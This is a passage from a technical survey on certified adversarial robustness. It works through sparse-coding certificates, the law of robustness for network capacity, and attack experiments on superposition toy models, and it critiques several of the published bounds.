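The toy model recovers its features with a single multiplication by W^T, so every overlapping feature interferes with the result. Sparse coding, an older method of finding features, removes much of this interference by solving a small optimisation problem for each input. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) proves a certificate for classifiers that use sparse coding, and the certificate's formula includes a measure of feature overlap.

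### The encoder

A sparse-coding classifier has two parts. An encoder describes the input x as a combination of a few columns of W, and a linear classifier computes class scores from the coefficients. In this literature W is called a dictionary and its unit-length columns are atoms. The encoder's output, or code, is

z(x) = argmin_z ½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it drives most of them to exactly zero. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction.

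Suppose two atoms overlap by 0.5 and the input is exactly the first atom. A ReLU layer with biases of −0.2 computes readouts of 1 and 0.5 and outputs 0.8 and 0.3, where the 0.3 is entirely interference. The Lasso with λ = 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0, because the first atom already accounts for the input (derivation).

Murdock and colleagues explain that a ReLU layer with bias −λ performs the first step of a standard iterative algorithm for the Lasso with non-negative coefficients. One step is enough if the atoms are perpendicular, but the algorithm needs more steps as they overlap more.

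### Measuring overlap in small groups

When there are more atoms than dimensions, some combinations of atoms cancel completely, so two very different codes can produce the same reconstruction. A bound on how far the code moves is therefore possible only if few atoms are involved. The restricted isometry constant η_s is the smallest number for which

(1 − η_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + η_s)‖z‖²

holds for every z with at most s nonzero entries. It is zero for perpendicular atoms, and it reaches 1 when some group of s atoms can cancel.

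Computing η_s exactly is generally intractable, but it has simple upper bounds. The Babel function B(s) comes from the interference matrix G: add up the s largest off-diagonal entries of each row, in absolute value, and take the largest of these sums. The row-sum argument of the previous section, applied to blocks of s atoms, gives

η_s ≤ B(s − 1) ≤ (s − 1)μ

where μ is the mutual coherence. Coherence is the cruder measure, since it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the worst one.

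### The encoder gap

The certificate also depends on which atoms could enter the code if the input changed slightly. Let r = x − Wz(x) be the part of the input the code leaves unexplained. At the Lasso solution, |w_i · r| equals λ for every active atom and is at most λ for every inactive one. The difference λ − |w_i · r| is the atom's slack, and an inactive atom with a lot of slack is far from becoming active.

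The encoder gap τ_s(x) is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so at least n − s atoms have a slack of τ_s or more. Sulam and colleagues took this quantity from earlier work by Mehta and Gray. One can calculate it for each input without knowing how the data were generated.

### The certificate and its proof

Let M(x) be the margin, and let c be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Sulam and colleagues proved that no perturbation of length ν can change the label if

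ν ≤ min( τ_s(x)/2 , M(x) √(1 − B(s − 1)) / c )

This is a local Lipschitz certificate. Within a distance of τ_s/2, the difference between two class scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most c/√(1 − B(s − 1)). The certified radius is the smaller of τ_s/2 and the margin divided by this constant. Raising s increases the gap τ_s because it excludes more atoms, but it also increases B(s − 1), which makes the constant larger. One therefore computes the radius for each s and keeps the largest.

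For the proof, suppose the input changes by v, where ‖v‖ ≤ ν, and let q be the resulting change in the reconstruction Wz. The optimality conditions for the two inputs give ‖q‖² ≤ q · v, so ‖q‖ ≤ ‖v‖. The unexplained part r changes by v − q, which has length at most 2ν. Therefore, if τ_s > 2ν, the n − s atoms with the most slack all stay inactive.

The old code and the new one then draw on the same s atoms, and so does their difference. The definition of η_s therefore applies to that difference:

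√(1 − η_s) ‖z(x + v) − z(x)‖ ≤ ‖q‖ ≤ ν

The gap between two class scores shrinks by at most c times the distance the code moves. Replacing η_s with B(s − 1) gives the certificate.

The factor of 2 in the gap term is unnecessary. The squared length of v − q is ‖v‖² − 2 q · v + ‖q‖², which is at most ‖v‖² because ‖q‖² ≤ q · v. So r changes by at most ν, and τ_s can replace τ_s/2 in the certificate (derivation).

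Even so, the certificate can be very conservative. Take the three directions at 120 degrees, with x = w_1, λ = 0.2 and each coefficient used as the score for its own class. The code is (0.8, 0, 0), and the two inactive atoms each have a slack of 0.1. With s = 1, the margin term is 0.8/1.41, or 0.57, but the gap term limits the certified radius to 0.05, or 0.1 without the factor of 2. The label actually stays the same under every perturbation shorter than 0.75 (derivation). The certified radius is so much smaller mostly because the proof stops applying as soon as too many atoms might become active. In this example, the first atoms to enter have negative coefficients, which don't change the label.

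### How much overlap the certificate tolerates

Sulam and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054. That is close to the best possible. The Welch bound, which follows from the minimum of the frame potential, puts the coherence of n unit vectors in m dimensions at no less than

√((n/m − 1)/(n − 1))

or 0.041 in this case. The table gives the factor √(1 − (s − 1)μ), by which overlap multiplies the margin term, for these two coherences and for a less carefully spread dictionary with a coherence of 0.3 (derivation).

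| Atoms allowed, s | μ = 0.041 | μ = 0.054 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 | void |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0.49 | void |
| 19 | 0.51 | 0.17 | void |
| 20 | 0.47 | void | void |

At s = 20, the simple bound (s − 1)μ is 1.03 for the synthetic dictionary, which exceeds 1, so it gives no certificate. Even a dictionary with the theoretical minimum coherence would have no certificate from this bound at s = 26. With a coherence of 0.3, the bound can certify at most four active atoms. The Babel function can allow more because it sums the actual overlaps.

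A large enough encoder gap is a separate requirement. Sulam and colleagues show that one must exist if the input is a combination of k atoms plus a small noise vector of length ν, and k is below (1 + 1/μ)/3, which for their dictionary means at most six atoms. Their printed lower bound on the gap, λ − 7.5μν, omits the factor k and the direct effect of the noise. The corrected bound, λ − ν − 7.5kμν, is still positive for six atoms at the λ = 4ν they use (derivation). Many inputs outside this range also have a positive gap, so measuring the gap is better than relying on the guarantee.

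For the experiment, the researchers made unit-length inputs from the dictionary, labelled them with a random linear classifier and discarded those with a margin below 0.05. Projected gradient descent changed no labels within the smallest certified radius. They describe the bound as somewhat loose. If the classifier's weight vector has length one, the simple bound at s = 15 gives an input with the minimum margin a certified radius of at most 0.025, a fortieth of the input's length (derivation).

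Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 65,536 dictionary entries for activations with 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound allows a coherence as low as 0.015, which would permit 67 active entries. But a single pair of near-duplicates with an inner product of 0.9 would raise the coherence to 0.9 and reduce the limit to two. The Babel function would still permit eight if every other overlap stayed at 0.015 (derivation). A few redundant entries could therefore affect these limits more than the overall crowding of the dictionary.

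The certificate depends on the Babel function of the SAE's dictionary and the number of entries active on each input. Low values would still not certify a real SAE, because its encoder usually makes one feed-forward pass instead of solving the Lasso. Solving the Lasso with the SAE's dictionary could give a certificate for changes to the activations, but a further bound would have to connect those to changes in the image or text.

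### The test on handwritten digits

Sulam and colleagues also trained classifiers with 256 atoms on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The training loss combined the classification error with a penalty on the squared entries of I − W^T W. For unit-length atoms, this penalty is the sum of all squared overlaps, which equals the frame potential minus n (derivation). They first trained the dictionary to reconstruct images, then trained it together with the classifier while gradually raising λ to 0.2 or 0.3.

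During training, the researchers approximated the code with 25 steps of an iterative algorithm. At test time, they used the algorithm only to find the active atoms and then solved for the coefficients exactly, because the encoder gap is defined by the conditions at the exact solution. A certificate computed from an approximate code would not be valid without a bound on the approximation error.

On 200 test images, the sparse-coding certificate achieved certified accuracy comparable to that of randomised smoothing. It is deterministic and needs very little computation. Smoothing needs much more computation and a separate smoothed model for each noise level, and in this test it allowed up to a 0.01% chance of failure. However, smoothing works with any classifier, while the sparse-coding certificate covers only this one architecture.

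The penalty λ also limits the certified radius to at most λ/2, because no slack can exceed λ. This cap is 0.1 for one model and 0.15 for the other, where the theory assumes inputs of length at most 1. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 would double these caps (derivation). Raising λ also increases them, but it gives the classifier a simpler code and tends to reduce accuracy.

The digit test provides little evidence about superposition. MNIST images have 784 pixels and the dictionaries had only 256 atoms, about a third of a feature per dimension, so all the atoms could be perpendicular, and the penalty favored this. Sulam and colleagues do not report the coherence of the trained dictionaries, so it is unclear how much the remaining overlap reduced the certified radius. The synthetic dictionary had more atoms than dimensions, but only 1.2 per dimension, and its inputs were sparse by construction.

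### Exact certificates for linear features

If a classifier uses linear features and a linear readout, no encoder gap is needed and the certificate is exact. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives such certificates for features from sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Ordinary PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Sparse PCA restricts each direction to a small number of pixels, and the directions may then overlap.

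If the columns of W are the feature directions, the features of an input x are W^T x, and a two-class readout with weights u and bias b has the score u · W^T x + b. The certified radius in Euclidean distance is the margin divided by ‖Wu‖. Since ‖Wu‖² = u^T G u, where G = W^T W contains the overlaps between directions, the radius depends on the signs of the overlaps as well as their sizes (derivation).

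For example, suppose u has length one and gives equal weight to two features. If the features are perpendicular, the Lipschitz constant of the score is 1. An overlap of +0.2 raises it to 1.10, and an overlap of −0.2 lowers it to 0.89. For the same margin, the negative overlap increases the certified radius by 12% compared with perpendicular features. The certificate of Sulam and colleagues uses absolute values, so it cannot reflect this gain.

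Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity increases the radius by shrinking the norms in the denominator, but their definitions do not support this as a general rule for Euclidean distance. Every sparse direction has length one, so the spectral norm of W is at least 1, which is its value for ordinary PCA (derivation). Sparsity therefore cannot improve the general bound over that of ordinary PCA, though it may still help a particular readout.

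The argument is stronger when the adversary may change every pixel by up to ε, because the denominator is then the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Wu. For a unit vector spread over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this sum can be 28. For one that uses only 5% of the pixels, as in the experiments, it is at most 6.3 (derivation). The advantage shrinks when a readout combines many sparse directions that cover different pixels.

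Their experiments fit this pattern, with the largest gains under attacks of the second kind. At ε = 0.1, a one-step gradient attack on MNIST reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. However, the classifiers applied a small nonlinear network after the projection, so the exact certificates did not apply to them, and the researchers report no certified accuracy. The classifiers also used at most 200 directions for images of 784 or 1,024 pixels, so there was no superposition here either.

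### From one layer to several

Two years before the single-layer certificate, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) analysed networks with several layers of sparse coding in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*. They assumed that the classifier has access to the true dictionaries, that every input is exactly a sparse combination of atoms, and that its code is in turn a sparse combination of the next layer's atoms, and so on. They then derived bounds on how large a perturbation the classifier can withstand, based on the sparsity of the codes and the coherence of the dictionaries.

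Romano and colleagues compared two ways of computing the codes. Layered thresholding multiplies by W^T, subtracts a bias and applies a ReLU at each layer, as an ordinary feed-forward network does. Layered basis pursuit solves a Lasso problem at each layer and has the better guarantee. It also withstood one-step gradient attacks better on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But they acknowledge that their assumptions fail on these datasets, since nobody has access to the true model. The results are therefore evidence only of empirical robustness.

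The encoder gap replaces the assumptions about the data with a measurable quantity, but Sulam and colleagues proved their certificate only for a single layer. Such layers can in principle be stacked, though the error grows rapidly. With the synthetic dictionary at s = 15, the guaranteed bound on the perturbation roughly doubles at each layer and is 8.3 times the original after three. Each layer would also need an encoder gap larger than the perturbation that might reach it (derivation).

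Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the idea of a stable inactive set to feed-forward ReLU networks. If a neuron is far enough below its threshold, no small perturbation can switch it on, so its row and column can be removed from the adjacent weight matrices. The product of the spectral norms of these reduced matrices is a local Lipschitz constant. In a network they trained on MNIST, at most half of the neurons in each layer were active on any test image, and they report that the local constant is typically two to three times smaller than the global one.

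This certifies a deep network, though a fairly simple one. The improvement comes from inactive neurons, and overlap between features plays no explicit part in it. Muthukumar and Sulam measure coherence between the rows of a weight matrix, but only to bound how the output responds to changes in the weights, which they need for a result about performance on unseen data. They do not use this coherence measure to compute the certified radius for an input.

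### Coherence of a whole network

Murdock and colleagues tried to avoid the layer-by-layer accumulation of error by treating a whole network as one sparse-coding problem. For two layers with dictionaries W_1 and W_2, the combined dictionary is

( W_1   0 )

( −I   W_2 )

The −I block links the layers by requiring the second dictionary to reconstruct the first layer's code. After scaling the combined matrix's columns to unit length, one can calculate its coherence. The deep frame potential, computed from the squares of all the overlaps between columns, gives a lower bound on that coherence and is easier to minimise.

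Its minimum depends only on the architecture: the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers, add nonzero blocks to the matrix and make lower values possible. Across several families of image classifiers, architectures with a lower minimum tended to have lower error on held-out images and better adversarial robustness.

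These correlations may help in choosing an architecture, but two networks with the same architecture have the same minimum, even if one is robust and the other is not. The coherence of the combined matrix depends on the weights, but it is hard to interpret. If the columns of W_1 have length one, adding the −I block and rescaling halves every overlap between them, although W_1 is unchanged. Entries of W_2 also become overlaps between atoms of different layers (derivation). A lower value therefore need not mean that the features within any layer interfere less.

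The combined problem also suggests a different way to run the network, which *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) introduced as deep pursuit. This method updates the codes of all layers together over several rounds, with feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Unlike layered basis pursuit, it can handle skip connections. On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit with skip connections withstood attacks better than layered basis pursuit, and lower whole-network coherence was associated with greater robustness.

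The only attack in these experiments was a one-step gradient method, which is weaker than projected gradient descent, so the robustness may be overstated. The experiments also provide no certificate, because the proof by Sulam and colleagues requires exact solutions and these codes are not exact. Cazenavette and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds and let the network learn step sizes larger than those that guarantee convergence. In their ten-round models, the reconstruction error rose again over the last few rounds.

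These certificates are even harder to apply to ordinary deep networks. A feed-forward layer computes only the first step towards a sparse code, so guarantees for the exact code do not carry over to it. Murdock and colleagues note that training for classification often produces networks that perform well despite relatively high coherence and low sparsity, a combination that makes these certificates void. Their whole-network measure also does not apply directly to transformers, because attention changes the effective connections with every input.

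## Theory: how much capacity a small Lipschitz constant requires

The certificates above depend on how a network represents its inputs. The law of robustness instead describes how large a network must be to fit its training data with a small Lipschitz constant, regardless of its representation. Below, N is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions, k the number of neurons in a hidden layer and p the number of parameters. The meanings of n and m are unchanged.

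### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered data with nothing to learn: N random points on the unit sphere, each labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of

L ≥ c √(N/k)

for some fixed c > 0. Fitting alone takes only about N/d neurons, but L is then at least of order √d. Bringing L down to a constant takes about one neuron per example, which is d times as many. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, roughly 100 neurons can fit the labels with L around 10, and roughly 10,000 neurons are needed for L around 1 (ignoring constants).

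Bubeck and colleagues proved several special cases of the conjecture. In one, k neurons respond only to a k-dimensional projection of the input, which shrinks the distance between typical points by a factor of about √(k/d). The output must still change by 2 between points with opposite labels, so L ≥ c√(d/k), which matches the conjecture when N is close to d. They also proved the conjecture for polynomial activations of degree q when N is about d^q and the network is about as small as it can be while still fitting the data. For purely quadratic networks, they proved a stronger bound at every width.

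They also proved that, for networks without biases whose activation has Lipschitz constant 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least √(N/k). The proof covers at least some random datasets, and they note that standard inequalities extend it to most. The simplest certificates use this product in place of L. So even if a small network were smoother than the conjecture allows, a certificate computed from its layer norms could not reflect the extra smoothness.

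### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the law to almost any kind of model. Up to logarithmic factors, they proved that

L ≥ c (ε/σ) √(Nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and the model's mean squared training error is at least ε below σ². For a two-layer network, p is about kd, which gives back √(N/k).

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise a smooth function might fit them perfectly. The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, and the size of the parameters must be at most polynomial in N and d. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of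 such distributions.

The proof starts with a single L-Lipschitz function f, chosen independently of the data. By isoperimetry, either the region where f is close to +1 or the region where it is close to −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If the labels are random signs, f can fit them only if about half of the N examples land in that region, which happens with probability at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters can realise roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − Nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about Nd/L².

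The bound has the right order, because placing a smooth bump on each training example achieves a constant L with N(d + 1) parameters. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one does not avoid the bound, which depends only logarithmically on the original network's size.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They guessed that the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, rather than the full 784, so Nd is between one and ten million. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. These figures are closer to the law's prediction than to the classical rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images,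 not Lipschitz constants, and the attacks could change every pixel slightly.

The law describes how L scales but is of little use for calculating L for a particular network. In the version of the theorem with explicit constants, the factor in front of √(Nd/p) is about 1/100 for perfectly fitted random labels. With 784 dimensions and one parameter per example, this guarantees only L ≥ 0.28, which is weaker than the bound L ≥ 1 that holds for any function taking both values +1 and −1 on the unit sphere (derivation).

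### Which assumptions matter

The limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke constructed such a network with a single adjustable parameter and a very complicated activation function. It fits at least three quarters of the random labels with L of order d^1.5, even when N grows exponentially with d. The parameter can be extremely large, so its value can select one function from a huge list.

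For two layers, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that no such limit is needed if the activation is continuous and piecewise linear. For ReLU networks, the result is

L ≥ c ε √( N / ((k + 1) log(C(k + 1)Nd/ε)) )

for data drawn uniformly from a sphere in at least three dimensions, or from a Gaussian distribution in enough dimensions. This is the 2020 conjecture for ReLU networks up to one logarithmic factor.

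Unbounded weights allow infinitely many noticeably different parameter settings, so they cannot be counted as in the earlier proof. Shmalo counts the functions instead. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane. At a typical point of that hyperplane no other neuron switches, so the slope jumps by exactly that neuron's coefficient. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so the jump is at most 2L. Rewriting the network with one neuron per kink therefore removes large weights that cancel each other. For the same reason, duplicate neurons do not help, and k can be replaced by the number of distinct kinks as long as there are no more kinks than examples.

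The conjecture is still open without the logarithm, and for most widths with smooth activations. Shmalo proved it for arbitrary Lipschitz activations at width one, and at widths two and three for some ranges of N and d.

It is also unclear whether trained networks come close to the bound. Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random labels and found that the steepest sampled gradient grew roughly in proportion to √(N/k). Shmalo ran a small check with 192 examples. As the width rose from 24 to 384, √(N/k) fell from 2.83 to 0.71, but the steepest measured slope fell only from 5.52 to 4.75. Both checks sampled gradients at a limited number of points, so they may have underestimated L.

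An earlier result for networks with bounded weights is weaker than it looks. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved that

L ≥ (c/(AB)) √(N/k)

if the output weights have total length at most A and each neuron's input weights have length at most B. They describe this as resolving the conjecture for bounded weights. But such a network can fit random labels only if k is at least of order N/(AB)², and then the right-hand side is never more than a constant (derivation). The proof gives c ≈ 0.007, so the bound may well fall below the trivial L ≥ 1. The same objection applies to their result that a smooth fit requires a number of layers proportional to log N, since networks with such weights need that depth to fit random labels at all.

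Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and proved L ≥ cε√(N/p) for any distribution on a bounded set. They say this confirms the 2020 conjecture for polynomially bounded weights. However, the conjecture is stated in terms of neurons and their bound in terms of parameters, so for a two-layer network their bound is weaker by a factor of about √d (derivation). They also suggest that about N parameters may be enough for robust fitting. Their theorem leaves this possible for some distributions, but isoperimetric data still requires about Nd parameters.

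Wu and colleagues also proved that L is at least of order N^(1/d) for every function that fits below the noise level, however many parameters it has, because when N is large enough, some examples with conflicting labels lie very close together. For 60,000 examples, N^(1/d) is 1.01 in 784 dimensions and 2.1 in 15, so this bound matters only when the data have few effective dimensions.

### From Lipschitz constants to robust predictions

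A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that a network is fragile, because the network may be steep only in a tiny region where no data fall. Dohmatob (2021) makes this point in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* and therefore studies the root-mean-square length of the gradient. In simplified models of two-layer networks, memorising noisy labels raised this average too. If the hidden weights are random and only the output weights are trained, the average is at least of order √N when k and d grow in proportion. The bound does not improve with more neurons in that setting, so adding parameters may be necessary for smoothness without being sufficient.

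Rescaling all of a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary and proves a version of the law for a finite set of classifiers under isoperimetry. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in the set achieves on new data, the average distance is at most of order √(p/(Nd)) when d is large. Here p, the logarithm of the number of classifiers, plays the role of the parameter count. Keeping the average distance constant therefore takes about Nd parameters.

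They proved a similar limit, with an extra logarithmic factor, for the average of |g(x)|/L, where g is the score of a two-class network and its sign gives the predicted class. This ratio is the certified radius obtained from a global Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore limits the average certified radius of small networks that fit noisy labels, but it does not cover local certificates.

Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated each input's distance to the boundary by attacking it with growing perturbations, which gives an upper bound on the true distance. The estimated distance rose with width. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the ratio of margin to estimated Lipschitz constant also rose. These results agree with the law, but increasing the width changes much more than the parameter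 count.

Robust generalisation means that low error on attacked training inputs carries over to attacked test inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to the law. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. If an attack can move an input by at most ρ, the error on attacked training inputs is at most (√e + Lρ)², where e is the ordinary training error. The error on attacked test inputs is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise. With σ² = 0.25, e = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the attacked training error is at most 0.09 and the attacked test error is at least 0.25. The gap is therefore at least 0.16, and a smaller L would increase this lower bound. So a model that memorises noise can be smooth and still generalise badly under attack.

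From this gap, More and colleagues recover the N^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues. If they consider only functions with small loss, the bound also depends on ρ. Their argument covers all functions with a given Lipschitz constant and does not involve p, so it does not show that adding parameters improves accuracy on attacked test inputs.

### Two meanings of capacity

Under the law, a network needs more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Under the n/m bound, a layer of fixed width cannot hold more features without more average overlap. Two constructions that Bubeck and colleagues use show that neither result implies the other.

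A linear function fitted to the labels of 100 random examples in 1,000 dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of about 10, because the constant grows like √N, where N is the number of examples. This happens even though the network has only one neuron and one feature, so no features can overlap.

A second network has one ReLU neuron for each of 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. Each neuron's weight vector points at its example, and its bias is so negative that no other example activates it. If these neurons count as features, there are 100 per dimension, and the average squared Lipschitz constant of their linear readouts is at least 100. But the neurons' active regions do not overlap, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on the sphere. The number of features per dimension differs by a factor of 100,000 between the two networks, but the guarantees for L are about the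 same (derivation).

The two bounds also differ in that the law limits the response to a change in the network's input, while the n/m bound limits the response of a linear readout to a change in the features' activations.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) describe how features compete for room in a layer in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They define the capacity of feature i as

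C_i = G_ii² / Σ_j G_ij²

which is the same fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. In their toy model, the best allocation gives the most important features a whole dimension each, lets less important ones share, and leaves out the least important. Sparser inputs favour more sharing.

Since C_i equals 1/L_i² for unit-length directions,

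Σ_i 1/L_i² ≤ m

This implies the n/m bound and shows how much protecting particular features raises the constants of the others (derivation). In the earlier example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, giving one feature its own dimension lowers its constant from 2.24 to 1. The other 99 then share 19 dimensions, which raises their constants only to 2.28. Protecting ten features this way raises the constants of the other 90 to 3. In a wide layer, a few features that matter for safety could therefore be isolated with little increase in the constants of the rest.

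### Must less interference cost capacity?

The n/m bound supports Elhage and colleagues' inference that robustness reduces performance, but only if the width is fixed, the directions are already spread as evenly as possible and the network needs every feature. In the same example, the average squared constant then stays at 5 unless the network drops features, and reducing it to 2 means keeping only 40.

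If the directions are poorly arranged, rearranging them can remove some of the interference without losing any features. For example, two features in a plane that are only 10 degrees apart each have a capacity of 0.51, so nearly half of the space is wasted. Turning them to a right angle removes the overlap (derivation).

Widening the layer also avoids the loss. With 50 dimensions instead of 20, the same 100 features can have an average squared constant of 2, but the encoder needs 5,000 weights instead of 2,000. This is compatible with the law, since extra parameters only lower its bound on L. Widening helps only if training does not add enough features to restore the old ratio of features to dimensions.

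Finally, some features may not be worth keeping. A network that fits its training data below the noise level has to represent something about individual examples that doesn't help on new data. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that support early stopping. If training stops there, or the network later drops the features that only memorise noise, n/m can fall without any loss of accuracy on new data.

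## Controlled experiments: attacks on toy models with known features

Researchers know a toy model's features and how they overlap, so they can vary the overlap, attack the network and compare the damage with what the algebra predicts. Some of these networks are also simple enough that researchers can calculate their exact certified radii by hand.

### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues started this line of work in 2022. They allowed the adversary to change the input by 10% of the average input length, attacked each feature along its own row of G, and recorded the most harmful attack. As they made the data sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold. They noted that even unlimited training data might not help, because overlap is the best solution for a model of this size on sparse data.

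They plotted vulnerability against the number of features per dimension, which is an average over the whole layer, but each attack targets a single feature. The row-length formula connects the two because, in a tight frame, an attack adds n/m times as much squared error to the target feature's readout as it would if the features didn't overlap (derivation).

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data that ranged from fully dense to 90% zeros. Under the original attack, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Because the attack runs along the rows of G, the algebra already predicts most of this correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that overlap would matter as much under other attacks.

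Changing the sparsity also changes the data used to compare the models. Gorton and Lewis point out that sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs, which should make the sparse models look more robust than they are. The attack also shrinks, from about 0.58 on dense data to about 0.18 at 90% sparsity (derivation), because its size is a fixed fraction of the input's norm. Both effects would weaken the observed trend, so the true trend may be steeper.

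### The dip at opposite pairs

An attack along a row of G is the best attack on one readout, but another attack may do more damage to the whole output. For their main results, Gorton and Lewis therefore took one step along the gradient of the total error, after adding a little noise to each input to keep inactive ReLUs from blocking the gradient. Vulnerability still rose with superposition, except for a striking dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They did not explain the dip, but conjectured that some patterns of overlap are more vulnerable than others.

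The ReLU may be the reason. In an opposite pair, the two readouts have opposite signs before the bias, so if the biases are zero or negative, at most one readout is active and passes on a change. The spectral norm of the Jacobian can then reach only 1.41, although λ_max is 2. The norm can reach 1.5 in a triangle, where two readouts can be active at once, and 2.13 in a pentagon, where three can. An adversary can therefore change the whole output less with opposite pairs than with triangles, even though opposite pairs have more features per dimension (derivation).

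The constant for a single readout instead rises steadily from the triangle to the opposite pair and the pentagon, which fits the near-perfect correlation under the original attack. The calculation assumes zero biases and perfectly regular shapes, which trained models only approximate. But it shows that the number of features per dimension can rise while the network's worst-case response falls.

### Adversarial training and dropped features

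If overlap makes a network vulnerable, training against attacks should reduce the overlap. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly by attacking a random feature at each step. Superposition fell, but it disappeared only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input length.

Gorton and Lewis trained models on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks 10% as long as the input. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. The mean off-diagonal overlap in a robust model's interference matrix was about half that in a non-robust model's. The features were arranged very similarly in models with and without adversarial training. Many robust models were less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension.

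Mean overlap could have dropped because the features moved apart, because their directions became shorter, or because the network stopped representing some of them. If a network uses 40 features and drops 12, the mean overlap over all pairs roughly halves, even if the remaining 28 overlap with each other as much as before (derivation). Moving features apart would improve robustness without reducing capacity, while dropping features would confirm a trade-off between the two.

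Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted the features in the same kind of model, treating a feature as dropped if its column of W was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 78% to 90%. However, Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears consistently there. At 98% sparsity and above, both kinds of model kept every feature.

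Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 smaller features stood for the fragile but predictive patterns that some researchers blame for adversarial examples. Adversarial training dropped exactly these 70 at every sparsity level. Ordinary training dropped none of them at 88% and 90% sparsity, so the network could represent all 100 features at those levels.

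The sizes Elimadi chose make this result unsurprising. At 80% sparsity, the adversary's budget is about 1.3, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2. About 14 small features are active at a time, and the adversary can erase all of them with a change of length 0.75 or less. The network loses little by dropping the small features, since all 70 together make up about 0.3% of the data's average squared length (derivation). The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that are small compared with the attack, but not what happens to a feature that is both fragile and important to the task.

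Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more than the kept ones, but this result is hard to interpret. The printed interference matrix is WW^T, which has 20 rows and compares hidden units, while comparing the 100 features requires W^T W. The text describes overlaps between columns, so the mistake may be only in the formula.

A second problem is that the overlaps are summed with their signs. The sums for the kept features were close to −1, which Elimadi takes as evidence of opposite pairs. But whenever unit vectors add up to zero, each vector's overlaps with the others sum to exactly −1, so triangles and tetrahedra would give the same value (derivation). This problem does not affect the count of 70 dropped features, which uses only the column lengths.

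### A classifier with a known right answer

The models so far reconstruct their input and have no classes, so there is no clear point at which an attack succeeds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier instead. Its input consists of n groups of numbers, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input to m numbers and computes the class scores from them, without ReLUs or biases. The inputs of a class share a direction in the compressed space, so one can treat each class as a single feature. (This is the October 2025 version of the paper. The title and some of the numbers changed in the final version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.)

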